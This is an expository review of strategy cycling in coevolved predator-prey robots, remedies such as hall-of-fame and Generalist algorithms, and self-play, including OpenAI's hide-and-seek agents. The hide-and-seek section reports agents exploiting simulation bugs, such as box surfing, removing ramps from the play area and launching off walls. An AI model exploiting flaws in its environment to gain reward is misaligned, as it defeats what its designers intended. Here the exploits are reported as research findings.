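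The adaptive predators gained the most. A fixed predator needed accurate connection strengths to track its prey in both directions, and usually tracked well in only one. An adaptive predator mainly needed to inherit connections with the right signs. When the prey appeared on one side of its view, the connections from the active light detectors grew stronger and the predator accelerated in the right direction.

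In a contest from generation 70, the prey kept driving in the same circle. The predator turned three times while its visual connections gradually strengthened, and on the fourth turn it drove straight at the prey. Neither its genotype nor the prey's behaviour had changed, so the predator's change in behaviour came from what it had experienced in the previous few seconds.

The prey did not benefit in the same way. Their connections strengthened near walls, where their infrared sensors were active. This made them faster but gave them no new kinds of behaviour. They also had to keep rebuilding useful connection strengths, which worked for avoiding walls, but a predator left them little time. Infrared sensors detect another robot only within about a centimetre, and a predator moving at 80 mm per second covers that distance in about an eighth of a second, which allows only one or two updates.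 The predator could see its prey from across the arena.

To check whether the predators led only because of the prey's difficulties, Floreano and Nolfi tested adaptive predators against prey that had evolved with fixed controllers. The adaptive predators led by 42, while fixed predators trailed the same prey by 12. Learning therefore helped the predators, although the comparison used only one run of each kind and these prey had never evolved against adaptive predators.

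In a further experiment, Floreano and colleagues added one bit to each connection to set whether it was noisy or adaptive. The predators consistently evolved adaptive connections and almost always won. The prey went back and forth between the two types, with no effect on the results. This strengthens the case that predators benefit from learning but weakens the case that prey benefit from noise, since the prey did not settle on noisy connections when both types were available.

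Floreano and colleagues conclude that changes during an agent's lifetime made the swings in fitness smaller and less frequent, because a predator could switch between chasing to the left and chasing to the right without waiting for a mutation. This switch is modest, since both are forms of chasing. They report no predator that learnt during a contest to lie in wait instead.

### Full-general and plastic-general agents

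Nolfi and Floreano distinguish two ways an agent can cope with a whole set of opponents. A full-general agent has one strategy that works against all of them. A plastic-general agent has several strategies and picks one to suit the opponent it meets.

Both may win the same contests, but the full-general agent has the advantage that it responds correctly from the start. The plastic-general agent first has to find out what it is facing. In the illustrative odds, hiding gives the prey a 0.3 chance of escape from a chasing predator and 0.9 from a waiting one, while running gives 0.8 and 0.4. A prey might therefore try to recognise the predator and respond accordingly. If it chooses correctly with probability q, its chances of escape are

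against a chasing predator: 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q  
against a waiting predator: 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q

With q = 0.9 these are 0.75 and 0.85, well above the 0.6 that the prey can guarantee by choosing at random. With q = 0.5 they are 0.55 and 0.65, so recognition at chance level gains the prey nothing on average. The calculation leaves out the risk that the predator catches the prey before the prey has decided.

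The boundary between the two types depends partly on what counts as one strategy. One could describe the hybrid prey as having two strategies and a sensor that selected between them, or as having the single strategy "circle until something comes close, then run".

Nolfi and Floreano doubt that any strategy available to their robots can beat every opponent. They took the best predators and prey from the original experiment and two variations of it, and evolved new opponents against each one separately. In every case, evolution soon produced an opponent that won all or nearly all of its contests, even against agents that had beaten a wide range of others. They conclude that in some tasks there may always be a simple, specialised strategy that beats any given complex one.

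Every champion tested had a weakness, but one without a weakness may still be possible. The networks were tiny, and a controller with more units or better sensors might handle more cases. Still, the result makes it less surprising that populations of such simple robots kept changing strategy.

### Whether cycling favours agents that change easily

If no strategy works against every opponent, a population will probably cycle through strategies, and Nolfi and Floreano argue that this cycling affects which agents survive. A parent's strategy may soon stop working, so its family line is more likely to continue if its offspring need only a few mutations to adopt another that works. Over time, selection should therefore favour agents predisposed to change in useful directions, and the cycles should become shorter.

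*Learning and evolution* describes learning as a way to adapt to changes that happen too quickly for evolution to track. An agent that could switch strategy during a contest would not have to wait for a mutation in its offspring. This ability might also be easier to evolve after many cycles, because the agents would by then be only a few changes away from the other strategy. Nolfi and Floreano therefore suggest that cycling may eventually produce plastic-general agents, if the genotype can encode some form of change during life.

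Selection rewards the ability to change strategy only when a change is needed. In the best run of 1998, strategies lasted 15 generations or more, during which mutations could destroy a predisposition to change without affecting any agent's score. A run of 100 generations with only a few shifts may be too short for the effect to build up, and the few known dates from that run show no sign of shorter cycles.

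Nolfi and Floreano called the idea a hypothesis and presented no test of it in 1998. The experiments with adaptive controllers tested part of it, showing that selection can favour learning in predators and that learning can reduce the swings in fitness. But the researchers built the ability to learn into the genotype from the start, and did not compare populations that cycled with populations that did not. Learning may have helped the predators simply by making tracking easier, which would be useful even if the prey never changed strategy.

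A direct test would be to evolve some populations under conditions that produce cycling and others under conditions that don't, and compare how much learning evolves in each. One could test the claim about mutations by changing a few bits in the genomes of champions from early and late generations and counting how often the altered robots adopt the other strategy. If Nolfi and Floreano are right, this should happen more often in the later champions.

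### What an observer could miss

A conditional controller can look like a simple one if tests use only one kind of opponent. Against predators that keep their distance, the hybrid prey would drive in circles, and an observer would probably classify them as hiders. If the predators began to chase, the same prey would speed off around the arena. The observer would see a new strategy even though the prey had not evolved any further.

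Switching strategy within a lifetime could also be mistaken for a strategy shift between generations. Suppose the prey champions of ten successive generations all have the same hybrid controller, and the predators change from waiting to chasing after the fifth. The prey's recorded behaviour would change from circling to running. Nolfi and Floreano measured each champion's average speed against the opposing champion of its own generation, so their plot cannot rule out such cases. Testing the earlier and later prey against the same predators would show that the prey themselves had not changed. However, the abrupt genetic differences that Floreano and Nolfi found between champions suggest that many of the shifts were real.

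More tests will reveal a prey's second behaviour only if some of them include the conditions that trigger it. If 5% of contests trigger it, an observer has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing it in ten contests and less than a 5% chance of missing it in 60. But if no test opponent comes close enough to trigger the sensors, the observer will miss it however many contests there are.

The length of the test also matters when a controller is adaptive. The predator from generation 70 turned three times before it drove at its prey, so a contest that stopped after the second turn would have shown a robot that only turned on the spot.

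When conditions change, an agent may fall back on a strategy that worked for its ancestors, or do something that never helped any of them. Its network produces some output for any combination of sensor readings, including combinations its ancestors never encountered, so the resulting behaviour may never have been under selection. A useful response can also decay if it is not needed for a while, as wall avoidance did in the physical predators.

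## What makes strategy shifts rarer

In the basic robot experiment, selection rewarded success against the champions of the last ten generations, and the prey's poor senses limited how far they could improve any one strategy. Researchers have tried changing the opponents, the senses and the arena, usually while keeping the same fitness function. Most of these changes helped, but the studies usually measured whether later agents beat more opponents than earlier ones, and few counted strategy shifts. A population that progresses steadily isn't cycling through the same strategies, but it may still replace one strategy with a better one.

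### Testing against a hall of fame

In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed keeping the champion of every generation in a "hall of fame" and using these past champions as test opponents. Nolfi and Floreano tried this in ten new runs. Each robot still had ten contests, but against opponents picked at random from all earlier generations. The sensors, the arena and the 1-or-0 score stayed the same.

A mixed list of opponents favours robots that can deal with several strategies. Using the illustrative odds from earlier, suppose a hybrid prey escapes either kind of predator 70% of the time. If all ten opponents chase, runners escape 80% of the time and displace the hybrid. If five chase and five lie in wait, hiders and runners each escape 60% of the time overall, so the hybrid does best.

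An archive also changes more slowly than a list of recent champions. Suppose that by generation 60 the predator champions have chased in 40 generations and lain in wait in 20, so that running is the better strategy for the prey. If every new predator champion lies in wait, hiding catches up after 20 generations, when waiting predators make up 40 of the 80 in the archive. Starting from generation 600, with the same proportions in the archive, it would take 200 generations. With a list of only the last ten champions, all chasers at first, it would take five. With an archive, a brief change in one side's strategy therefore no longer forces the other side to change.

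In Nolfi and Floreano's runs, the robots used the same classes of strategy as before, but the populations generally refined their current strategies instead of suddenly switching to another class. In the master tournament, the average performance of both sides rose over the 100 generations and ended close to the maximum. Even in the best run, though, the prey went through two periods when they lost to most of the predators from a few generations earlier.

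Nolfi and Floreano also tested the best predator and prey from each run against the best from the ten standard runs. The hall-of-fame robots did better, but the results varied a lot between runs and the difference was smaller than in the master tournament. One likely reason is that the master tournament uses opponents from the same run, which are the ones a hall of fame trains robots to beat.

The method's drawback is that current opponents have less and less influence on selection as generations pass. At generation 100, ten opponents drawn at random include on average only one from the last ten generations.

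Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, point out the same effect in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. They used a language model to propose mutations, and each round produced a new program that had to compete against all previous champions. Over many rounds, the programs became more successful against a separate set of human-written ones, while a program evolved against a single opponent defeated only about 28% of that set. But each new champion changed the fitness function less than the one before.

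### Giving the prey a camera

Nolfi and Floreano expected that prey with better senses could improve their strategy instead of abandoning it. They gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view, divided into five sectors of 48 degrees. The view was much wider than the predator's 36 degrees because a fleeing robot seldom has its pursuer in front of it. The opponents again came from the last ten generations, and the fitness function did not change.

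The prey now usually won, which is a drawback if one wants a balanced contest. But both sides did significantly better in the master tournament as the generations passed, and Nolfi and Floreano conclude that the arms race continued for several generations without falling into a cycle. They do not list these prey's strategies or say when any shifts happened, so the evidence that the prey refined their strategy is indirect. The results are still good evidence that the fitness function alone does not determine whether a population cycles, since the same function produced cycling in one kind of body and progress in another.

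Better senses may not always make strategy shifts rarer. In Cliff and Miller's simulations, where the eyes could evolve too, pursuers usually ended up with eyes at the front and evaders with eyes at the sides or back. Yet Cliff and Miller described both as specially adapted to their opponents' current strategies. Their simulations used a more complicated fitness function and genetic encoding than the robot experiment, so it is hard to tell why the results differed.

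### Why the hall of fame lost its advantage

Nolfi and Floreano then combined the camera with the hall of fame. Scores in the master tournament rose even more, especially for the prey. But the champions from these runs tended to lose to those from the standard camera runs.

The standard agents' advantage was clearest for the predators. Both kinds of prey escaped less often from standard predators than from hall-of-fame predators. The results for prey were mixed, as each kind of predator had more trouble catching prey evolved by the same method as itself. Results again varied widely between runs.

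The likely explanation is that the hall of fame had become less useful while its drawbacks remained. A hall of fame stops a population from dropping strategies that work against older opponents. This mattered for prey with infrared sensors, which otherwise cycled. Prey with cameras could keep improving without it, so there was less cycling to prevent.

The hall of fame still filled the contests with outdated opponents. If a predator at generation 100 can catch every prey from the first 50 generations, about half of its ten contests don't distinguish it from other good predators. In the standard setup, a predator meets ten recent champions, so its contests remain difficult. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that the hall of fame might do even worse in longer runs, as the share of old opponents grows.

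In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) add that an archive may contain only a few distinct kinds of opponent, so that a population settles too early on a solution that fits them. They say that the hall of fame produced less effective robots than the plain method in 1998, but this is true only of the runs with cameras. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, for example by removing only the easy opponents from the archive.

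### Five arenas instead of one

A sudden change of strategy can destroy other abilities, such as avoiding obstacles. Nolfi and Floreano reasoned that such changes would be rarer in surroundings where those abilities are always useful. A robot that has to avoid obstacles whatever its opponent does would do badly with a new strategy that makes it crash into them.

They therefore gave each robot two contests in each of five arenas instead of ten contests in one. The arenas measured between 35 and 60 cm across. Three contained small cylinders, and one of these also had an inner wall with a doorway. The prey had no camera, and the opponents were again recent champions.

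Performance in the master tournament rose significantly in some runs, including the best one, but the average over all ten runs rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations. Nolfi and Floreano conclude that a richer environment may delay cycling. They also see a drawback, because the more a robot's success depends on fixed surroundings, the less its opponents contribute to its evolution.

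Simione and Nolfi later added a single cylinder, 10 cm wide and tall enough to hide behind, to the centre of a larger arena. The cylinder had no effect on whether the populations made progress. This weakens the case for richer surroundings, although one obstacle provides much less variety than five arenas. They also made the predators as fast as the prey, so the obstacle was not the only change.

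The same reasoning suggests that a population should shift less often if it evolves against several other populations at once, because a new strategy would have to work against all of them. Nolfi and Floreano mention this possibility but do not test it.

### The Generalist algorithm

A hall of fame protects old abilities by testing robots against opponents from the past. Simione and Nolfi's Generalist algorithm uses only current opponents, but keeps most of them aside for a later check. With 80 predators and 80 prey, it works like this when the predators are evolving:

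1. **Choose ten prey.** The program sorts the 80 prey into ten groups, putting together those that have similar results against the predators. It takes the fittest prey from each group.
2. **Choose ten predators.** For each chosen prey, the program picks the predator that does best against it.
3. **Evolve the ten predators for 100 generations.** In each generation, every predator produces one mutated copy, which replaces it if the copy does at least as well against the ten prey.
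4. **Check the results.** The ten evolved predators compete against all 80 prey, including the 70 they did not train on.
5. **Keep the best 80.** The program ranks the evolved predators together with the 80 original ones and discards the worst ten.

After 500 generations, the two sides swap roles. Because the original predators stay in the ranking, the population loses nothing it already had if a round of evolution fails.

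The next table shows how the check works, with invented scores for one predator before evolution and for two possible results:

| | Against the 10 | Against the other 70 | Against all 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original predator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Specialised version | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Generally better version | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The specialised version would win easily if selection ranked predators only on the ten training opponents, but selection uses all 80, and against those it ranks below the predator it came from. The ranking also gives more weight to success against strong prey, so a predator can survive by beating opponents that most others can't.

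The check can protect an ability only if that ability still helps against some of the current opponents. If all 80 prey were runners, a predator could forget how to catch hiding prey without losing any points. Simione and Nolfi acknowledge that a limited set of opponents can't guarantee global progress, but they argue that few strategies work against many different opponents, so those that do are likely to work against others too.

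One study evolved simulated predator and prey robots in five runs of 150,000 generations. The robots had all-round cameras and larger neural networks than those of 1998. Predators scored higher the sooner they caught the prey, and prey scored higher the longer they avoided capture. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey from the same generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey from the last generation scored about 0.75 against predators from the same generation and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000.

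The predators kept improving against past opponents, which is called historical progress, until about generation 130,000, and the prey did so until about 140,000. To look for global progress, Simione and Nolfi tested robots from different generations against opponents from the final generation, which none of the earlier robots had met. Against these opponents, the predators improved until about generation 80,000 and the prey until 120,000.

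A plain algorithm that tested all 80 agents against all 80 current opponents, with no separate check, showed neither kind of progress. This is the best evidence for the Generalist algorithm, because both algorithms used the same robots and score. It also suggests that facing many current opponents is not enough by itself to produce progress. A simplified Generalist algorithm, without the grouping and the extra weight for strong prey, still made progress, but the full version produced significantly better robots.

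The extra check takes little computation. If each pairing takes one contest, ten predators need 10,000 contests against ten prey over 100 generations, and the final check adds 800. The plain algorithm needs 640,000 contests for the same number of generations.

We cannot tell from the experiment how often strategies changed. Simione and Nolfi compared robots every 10,000 generations, so whole cycles like those of 1998 could have occurred between samples. The robots also kept adapting to their opponents until the end of the runs. The algorithm prevented strategy changes from cancelling out earlier gains, but it may not have made the changes rare.

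Simione and Nolfi measured the complexity of the robots' behaviour by how much their speed and turning varied from moment to moment. Complexity rose until about generation 90,000 under the Generalist algorithm and did not change significantly under the plain one. Some improvements made behaviour simpler, though, so we can't use this measure to distinguish a change of strategy from refinement either.

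### Four methods compared

Nolfi and Pagliuca compared a later version of the Generalist algorithm with three methods that use archives:

- **Archive** is the ordinary hall of fame, with ten opponents drawn at random.
- **Maxsolve\*** limits the archive to 25,000 opponents. When it is full, the program removes an agent that did no better than some other archived agent against opponents from any part of the run.
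- **Archive\*** evolves ten separate populations on each side and puts their champions into a shared archive, which makes the opponents more varied.
- **Generalist** has no archive. Every 20 generations it evolves copies of ten agents against ten strong opponents, and the copies replace the worst agents in the population if they do better against all 80 opponents.

The simulated predators and prey competed in an arena three metres square, and each method had ten runs of 75 billion time steps. At ten steps per second, each run covered nearly 240 years of robot time. Archive\* and Generalist tested about ten times as many altered copies per generation as Archive, so the same number of steps gave them roughly a tenth as many generations.

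Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten phases and compared robots from different phases. With all four methods, later robots were better overall than earlier ones. Robots evolved with the Generalist method improved from each phase to the next, while those evolved with the other three sometimes got worse, though less often than they improved. This explains why the abstract, which is confusing on its own, states both that all four methods lead to global progress in the long term and that only the Generalist method can produce global progress during evolution.

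The robots from the end of the runs show the same difference. Under the Generalist method, they did better the older their opponents were, all the way back to the first generation. Under Archive and Maxsolve\*, this was true only for opponents from the last four phases. Some opponents from earlier phases were harder to beat than younger ones, as one would expect if the populations had lost some of their earlier abilities.

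Nolfi and Pagliuca then tested the ten champion predators and ten champion prey of each method against all 40 champions on the other side. These are the average scores:

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist champions were significantly better than all others, and Archive\* was significantly better than Archive. The difference between Archive and Maxsolve\* could be due to chance. The success of Archive\* suggests that a hall of fame works better when its members come from several populations.

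Scores varied widely around these averages from one pairing to another, with standard deviations of around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the ten Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from other methods, but the predator that a prey could send into a harmless spin was also a Generalist champion. Nolfi and Pagliuca did not include a plain algorithm with none of the remedies, so their results rank the remedies but don't show how much each one helps compared with using none.

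### Is cycling a failure?

These methods treat cycling as a fault. Nolfi and Floreano call it a problem, but they also argue that it may be the best available solution. If no strategy works against every opponent, the best a population can do is adopt whatever works against its current opponents, as a cycling population does.

The evidence is that newly evolved specialists could beat each champion from the basic, camera and five-arena experiments. The camera result is the most striking, because those champions came from populations that had made steady progress.

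The exception is the experiment with light sensors and obstacles, in which new predators failed to master the champion prey in 8 of 10 attempts. Predators that had evolved alongside these prey did better, so the failures show that a good counter-strategy can be hard to reach from a random start, not that the prey had found a general strategy. It was also possible to evolve very effective new prey against the best predators from the same experiment.

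*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that evolves a varied set of agents on one side against 50 fixed opponents, then swaps sides. To choose the next 50 opponents, the most successful version of the method tests about 1,000 candidates against the previous 50, groups them by which opponents they do worst against, and picks the best from each group. The tests use 50,000 contests, a third of the total for each generation.

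One of their three games was a chase between a fast cat that turned slowly and a slower mouse that could turn instantly. A score above 0.5 counted as a win. In 20 runs of ten generations each, no cat or mouse beat every opponent. The best cats beat a little over half the mice, and even the cat with the best worst-case result typically scored only 0.40 against its hardest opponent. Typically, every cat in a final set of 50 lost to at least one of the same two mice, and every mouse lost to at least one of the same three cats.

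For any given opponent, the final sets also usually contained an agent that could beat it. That was not true of the cats when the researchers chose opponents by the original method, so failing to find a winning agent may only mean that the search was poor. Anne and colleagues did not measure how long strategies lasted, and they note that there may be an unbeatable agent they did not find. But their results fit Nolfi and Floreano's view that every strategy can be beaten, and that a few different strategies can be enough to expose every agent's weakness.

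However, this does not make cycling the best response, because an agent may lose to a few specialists and still do well against most opponents. In the 1998 experiments, the hall of fame produced somewhat more general robots than the standard method did with the same bodies and sensors, so the cycling populations had missed better strategies that their robots could have used. Simione and Nolfi's comparison is clearer evidence, because their plain algorithm made no lasting progress in a contest where the Generalist algorithm improved the robots for tens of thousands of generations.

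Cycling through strategies may still have advantages. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) mentions that it can preserve diversity and prevent a population from concentrating on one strategy too early. For the prey in the robot contest, the value of cycling would also depend on how quickly they respond relative to the predators. With the illustrative odds, their chance of escape over the four stages of the cycle is 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. If all stages last equally long, the average is 0.6, the same as prey could guarantee by choosing at random between running and hiding. If the prey take two generations to respond to a change and the predators take ten, the average rises to about 0.77, because the prey spend most of the time in the stages they win. If those response times are reversed, the average falls to about 0.43, and the prey would do better by choosing at random.

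## Whether agents trained by reinforcement learning or built with language models shift in the same way

In the robot experiments, a new way of hunting or fleeing could take over a population because selection copied the robots that used it and discarded the rest. Reinforcement learning usually has no such population. It trains a neural network, called a policy, that takes in what an agent senses and gives a probability for each possible action. After the agent acts and collects rewards, training slightly raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and slightly lowers the probability of those that led to less.

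This procedure doesn't rank mutants, so a successful family line cannot suddenly take over. Two other likely causes of sudden shifts remain: strategies may beat one another in a circle, and a small change in a network may cause a large change in behaviour.

### How small adjustments add up

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated players of hide-and-seek with a common method called Proximal Policy Optimization. The method discourages large adjustments. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than a second network had predicted. Training raises the average of

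min(rA, cA)

where c equals r but cannot go below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the procedure gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round of training.

An action can still become common quickly at this pace. If it becomes 20% more likely in every round, its probability rises from 1% to more than 50% in 22 rounds, and training runs usually have thousands of rounds.

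A strategy that takes several steps can appear even more suddenly. Suppose an agent has to make ten correct decisions in a row to carry a ramp to a wall and climb over:

| Chance of each correct decision | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The chance of each decision has less than doubled, but the whole sequence succeeds about 600 times as often. Someone who watched a few games at each point would see no ramp use at first and a lot of it later. The same arithmetic explains long waits, because the agent has nothing to learn from until the sequence succeeds by chance.

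The rewards also depend on the opponents, as they did for the robots. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents change as it learns. If seekers learn to climb into shelters, a hider earns less by sitting in one, even though the reward rule is the same. Baker and colleagues used one network for both hiders and seekers, and included each player's team in its input. Agents trained with separate networks went through the same stages but needed more games.

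### Why self-play can go in circles

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version of an agent to beat the previous one. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain when this leads to steady improvement. Let φ(v, w) be agent v's result against agent w, for example its probability of winning minus one half. In a transitive game, every agent has a rating f, and

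φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones, provided each of those beat its predecessor. In a cyclic game, each agent's results against all opponents average zero, so wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part is what the agents' ratings explain, where a rating is an agent's average result against all opponents, and the cyclic part is the rest.

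The theory covers only symmetric games, in which both players have the same role. Balduzzi and colleagues mention predators and prey as an asymmetric case outside its scope. However, one can make the robot contest symmetric by giving each agent a predator strategy and a prey strategy and having every pair of agents play twice, once in each role. An agent's result is then its own prey's chance of escape minus that of the other agent's prey. The illustrative odds used for the robots give these results:

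| First agent | Second agent | First agent's result | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chases, runs | Chases, hides | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Waits, runs | Chases, runs | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Waits, hides | Waits, runs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chases, hides | Waits, hides | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agents that chase have a rating of 0.05 and those that wait have −0.05, so the contest is almost entirely cyclic. If self-play always switched to the one that did best against the current agent, it would go through all four agents and return to the start.

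But a cycle need not include sudden changes. In what Balduzzi and colleagues call the disc game, each agent is a point in a disc, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

An agent beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. If it learns in small steps against a copy of itself, its strategy moves gradually clockwise around the disc and eventually returns to where it started. The theory can therefore explain why self-play returns to old strategies, but a sudden shift needs another cause, such as the ten-step sequence above.

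Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play in Colonel Blotto, a highly cyclic game in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins the areas where it has placed more coins than its opponent. The last agent from self-play did worse than agents from three methods that trained against a mixture of earlier agents. When the researchers counted every agent self-play had produced, not only the last, self-play did slightly better than two of the three methods. This suggests that self-play had found useful strategies that the last agent no longer used.

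### Six stages of hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment is a good test of whether such changes occur in practice. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Players could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward. At each step after that, each hider received 1 if no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Players who went too far outside the play area received −10. Players received no reward for using boxes or ramps.

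Baker and colleagues repeated the training three times and describe six stages:

| Stage | What the players did | Approximate number of games before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chased and hiders ran away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders locked boxes together or against walls to build forts | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers used ramps to climb into the forts | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them | 110 million |
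| 5 | Seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode it to the fort | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders locked all the boxes before building a fort | No published figure |

These numbers are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues say their standard setup needed 132 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth stage.

The hiders learned to counter the ramps after another 10 million games, but the seekers needed another 270 million to get past that defence. One likely reason is that the hiders already knew how to move and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps, while the seekers had to learn to ride a box, which required a long sequence of unusual actions.

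### New strategies and old ones

Each stage brought something new, and Baker and colleagues do not report a return to an earlier strategy. Hiders in the fourth and sixth stages still built forts, but took extra precautions first. The fifth stage comes closest to a return, because seekers used ramps again, though in a different way. The sequence therefore looks more like an arms race than like the robots' cycle.

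Agents can combine strategies in hide-and-seek more easily than in the robot contest. A robot prey cannot sit still and race around the arena at the same time, so it has to give up one strategy to adopt the other. Hiders can lock the ramps and then build a fort in the same game. If there is time for both, they can counter the seekers' latest strategy without becoming vulnerable to an older one.

Time did become a problem by the sixth stage. The hiders' rewards kept falling after they learnt to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often could not finish in time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than single hiders, and teams of three locked 36% more. With even less time, the hiders might have had to choose which attack to defend against, which could have produced a cycle.

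The absence of a reported return doesn't prove that the players kept all their earlier abilities. Baker and colleagues did not run a master tournament, in which agents from different stages would play each other, but they did use the networks from each stage as a starting point for other tasks. In one task, an agent had to find and lock a box and then return to where it had started. Networks from the sixth stage did 20% better than networks from the first. In another, the agent watched boxes disappear behind a wall and had to report how many had gone each way. Networks from the first stage did extremely well, but later ones lost the ability, much as the physical robots had lost their wall avoidance.

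A policy may also drop a strategy that had worked. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, a developer of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, on its 40 days of self-play. The program discovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners of the board, then abandoned some of them for its own, although its goal was still to win. Silver doesn't mention how quickly each sequence disappeared or whether any came back, so his account is evidence of replacement but not of a sudden shift or a cycle.

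### How abrupt the stages were

The published numbers show when each strategy appeared but not how long it took to become common, so they cannot show whether a change was quick enough to count as a strategy shift. The move to ramp defence is the strongest candidate, because Baker and colleagues describe it as quick and it followed ramp use by only about 10 million games. However, an agent could still have changed gradually over that many games.

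Baker and colleagues also recorded how far the players moved boxes and ramps, and how many they locked. When the seekers learnt to ride boxes, box movement during the main part of the game increased only slightly. This would fit the seekers riding boxes in only some games. Every game had a new arrangement of walls and objects, so even a single policy could have adopted a strategy in one kind of layout long before adopting it in another.

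The experiment therefore partly supports the parallel with evolved robots. Under a constant reward rule, learned agents replaced one kind of behaviour with another in response to their opponents. The evidence that they did so suddenly is much weaker, and the experiment does not show cycling.

### The same reward with different surroundings

The robots' fitness function did not determine which strategy would prevail, and nor did the reward in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues varied the surroundings and left the reward alone:

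| Players per team | Walls | Boxes and starting positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Random | Random | Six stages |
| 1 | Random | Random | Six stages |
| 1 to 3 | None | Random | Four stages |
| 1 | None | Random | Two stages, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | None | Fixed | Two stages |

In a simpler arena where players could not lock the ramp, hiders dragged it into a room with them and blocked the doors with boxes. This served the same purpose as locking the ramps far away.

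Other variants added food that the hiders could eat while no seeker saw them. In one version, each piece of food disappeared when a hider came near, and another appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, hiders built a fort around all the places where food could appear. When the sides were a quarter as long, hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. This resembles the point where running overtakes hiding in the robot example. But the two results came from separate training runs, so they show that the outcome was sensitive to the surroundings, not that one agent changed suddenly.

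In another game, seekers earned rewards by collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. They found it "completely surprising" that the hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, then walled them in with boxes.

### Strategies that exploited the simulation

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence in the main game to end when the hiders learnt to lock the ramps away. OpenAI, the AI company where most of them worked, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted chasing, hiding and fort building, but not riding on boxes, which it called box surfing.

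Box surfing was possible because players moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulation let them do this even when they weren't standing on the ground. A player on top of a box could grab it and push itself along, taking the box with it. No real person could move a box this way.

Hiders also found an exploit outside the six stages. Packt Hub, relaying the company's list of surprises, reports that they abused the simulation of contact between objects to remove the ramps from the play area, which goes further than locking them at the edge. Removing the ramps would probably also have prevented box surfing, since the seekers needed a ramp to get onto a box.

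The same list includes seekers that launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle. In rare cases, before the researchers penalised leaving the play area, hiders took a box and kept running with it. The penalty changed the reward function, so a later switch away from endless running would not count as a strategy shift in the sense used here.

Box surfing shows how an opponent can lead agents to adopt a strategy they had not used before. The simulation allowed seekers to ride boxes from the first game, but they had little reason to do so while they could carry a ramp to a fort. Riding a box became worthwhile only after the hiders had taken the ramps away. A test of the seekers after 300 million games would probably have found no sign of box surfing, even though it later appeared without any change to the rules or the reward.

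The amount of training also affects which strategies an observer sees. Baker and colleagues normally updated the network from batches of 64,000 short excerpts from games. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage in the time allowed. A study that used only these smaller batches might have concluded that the agents had settled on their final strategies.

### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent

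*AgentGarten*, an October 2026 technical report by MirroS, repeats a version of hide-and-seek with an agent built on a pretrained model. One hider arranges the scene, then one seeker takes its turn. Both see the world only through generated first-person images, without coordinates or other hidden information, and act by writing short Python programs.

Hiders and seekers each start with an empty playbook for short notes, which may include code. After each round of five games, the agent in each role reviews its programs and what it saw, identifies failures and adds notes for the next round. The agent improves by revising written instructions, whereas Baker and colleagues' players improved through changes to a network's connections.

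Hiders were using panels to build a shelter by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, after at most 50. In the 2019 experiment, these strategies appeared after about 25 million and 100 million games. The MirroS researchers warn against treating the ratio as a measure of learning efficiency, because the earlier agents started with random networks and had to discover everything. A pretrained model starts with information about what ramps and shelters are for, and its training data may well have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment.

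The two strategies appeared in the same order as in 2019, but this is weak evidence of a common process, because there is little reason to carry a ramp to a shelter before anyone has built a shelter. The results also come from a single recorded run, and the comparison covers only these two strategies, not the later defences, where a return to older behaviour might have shown up.

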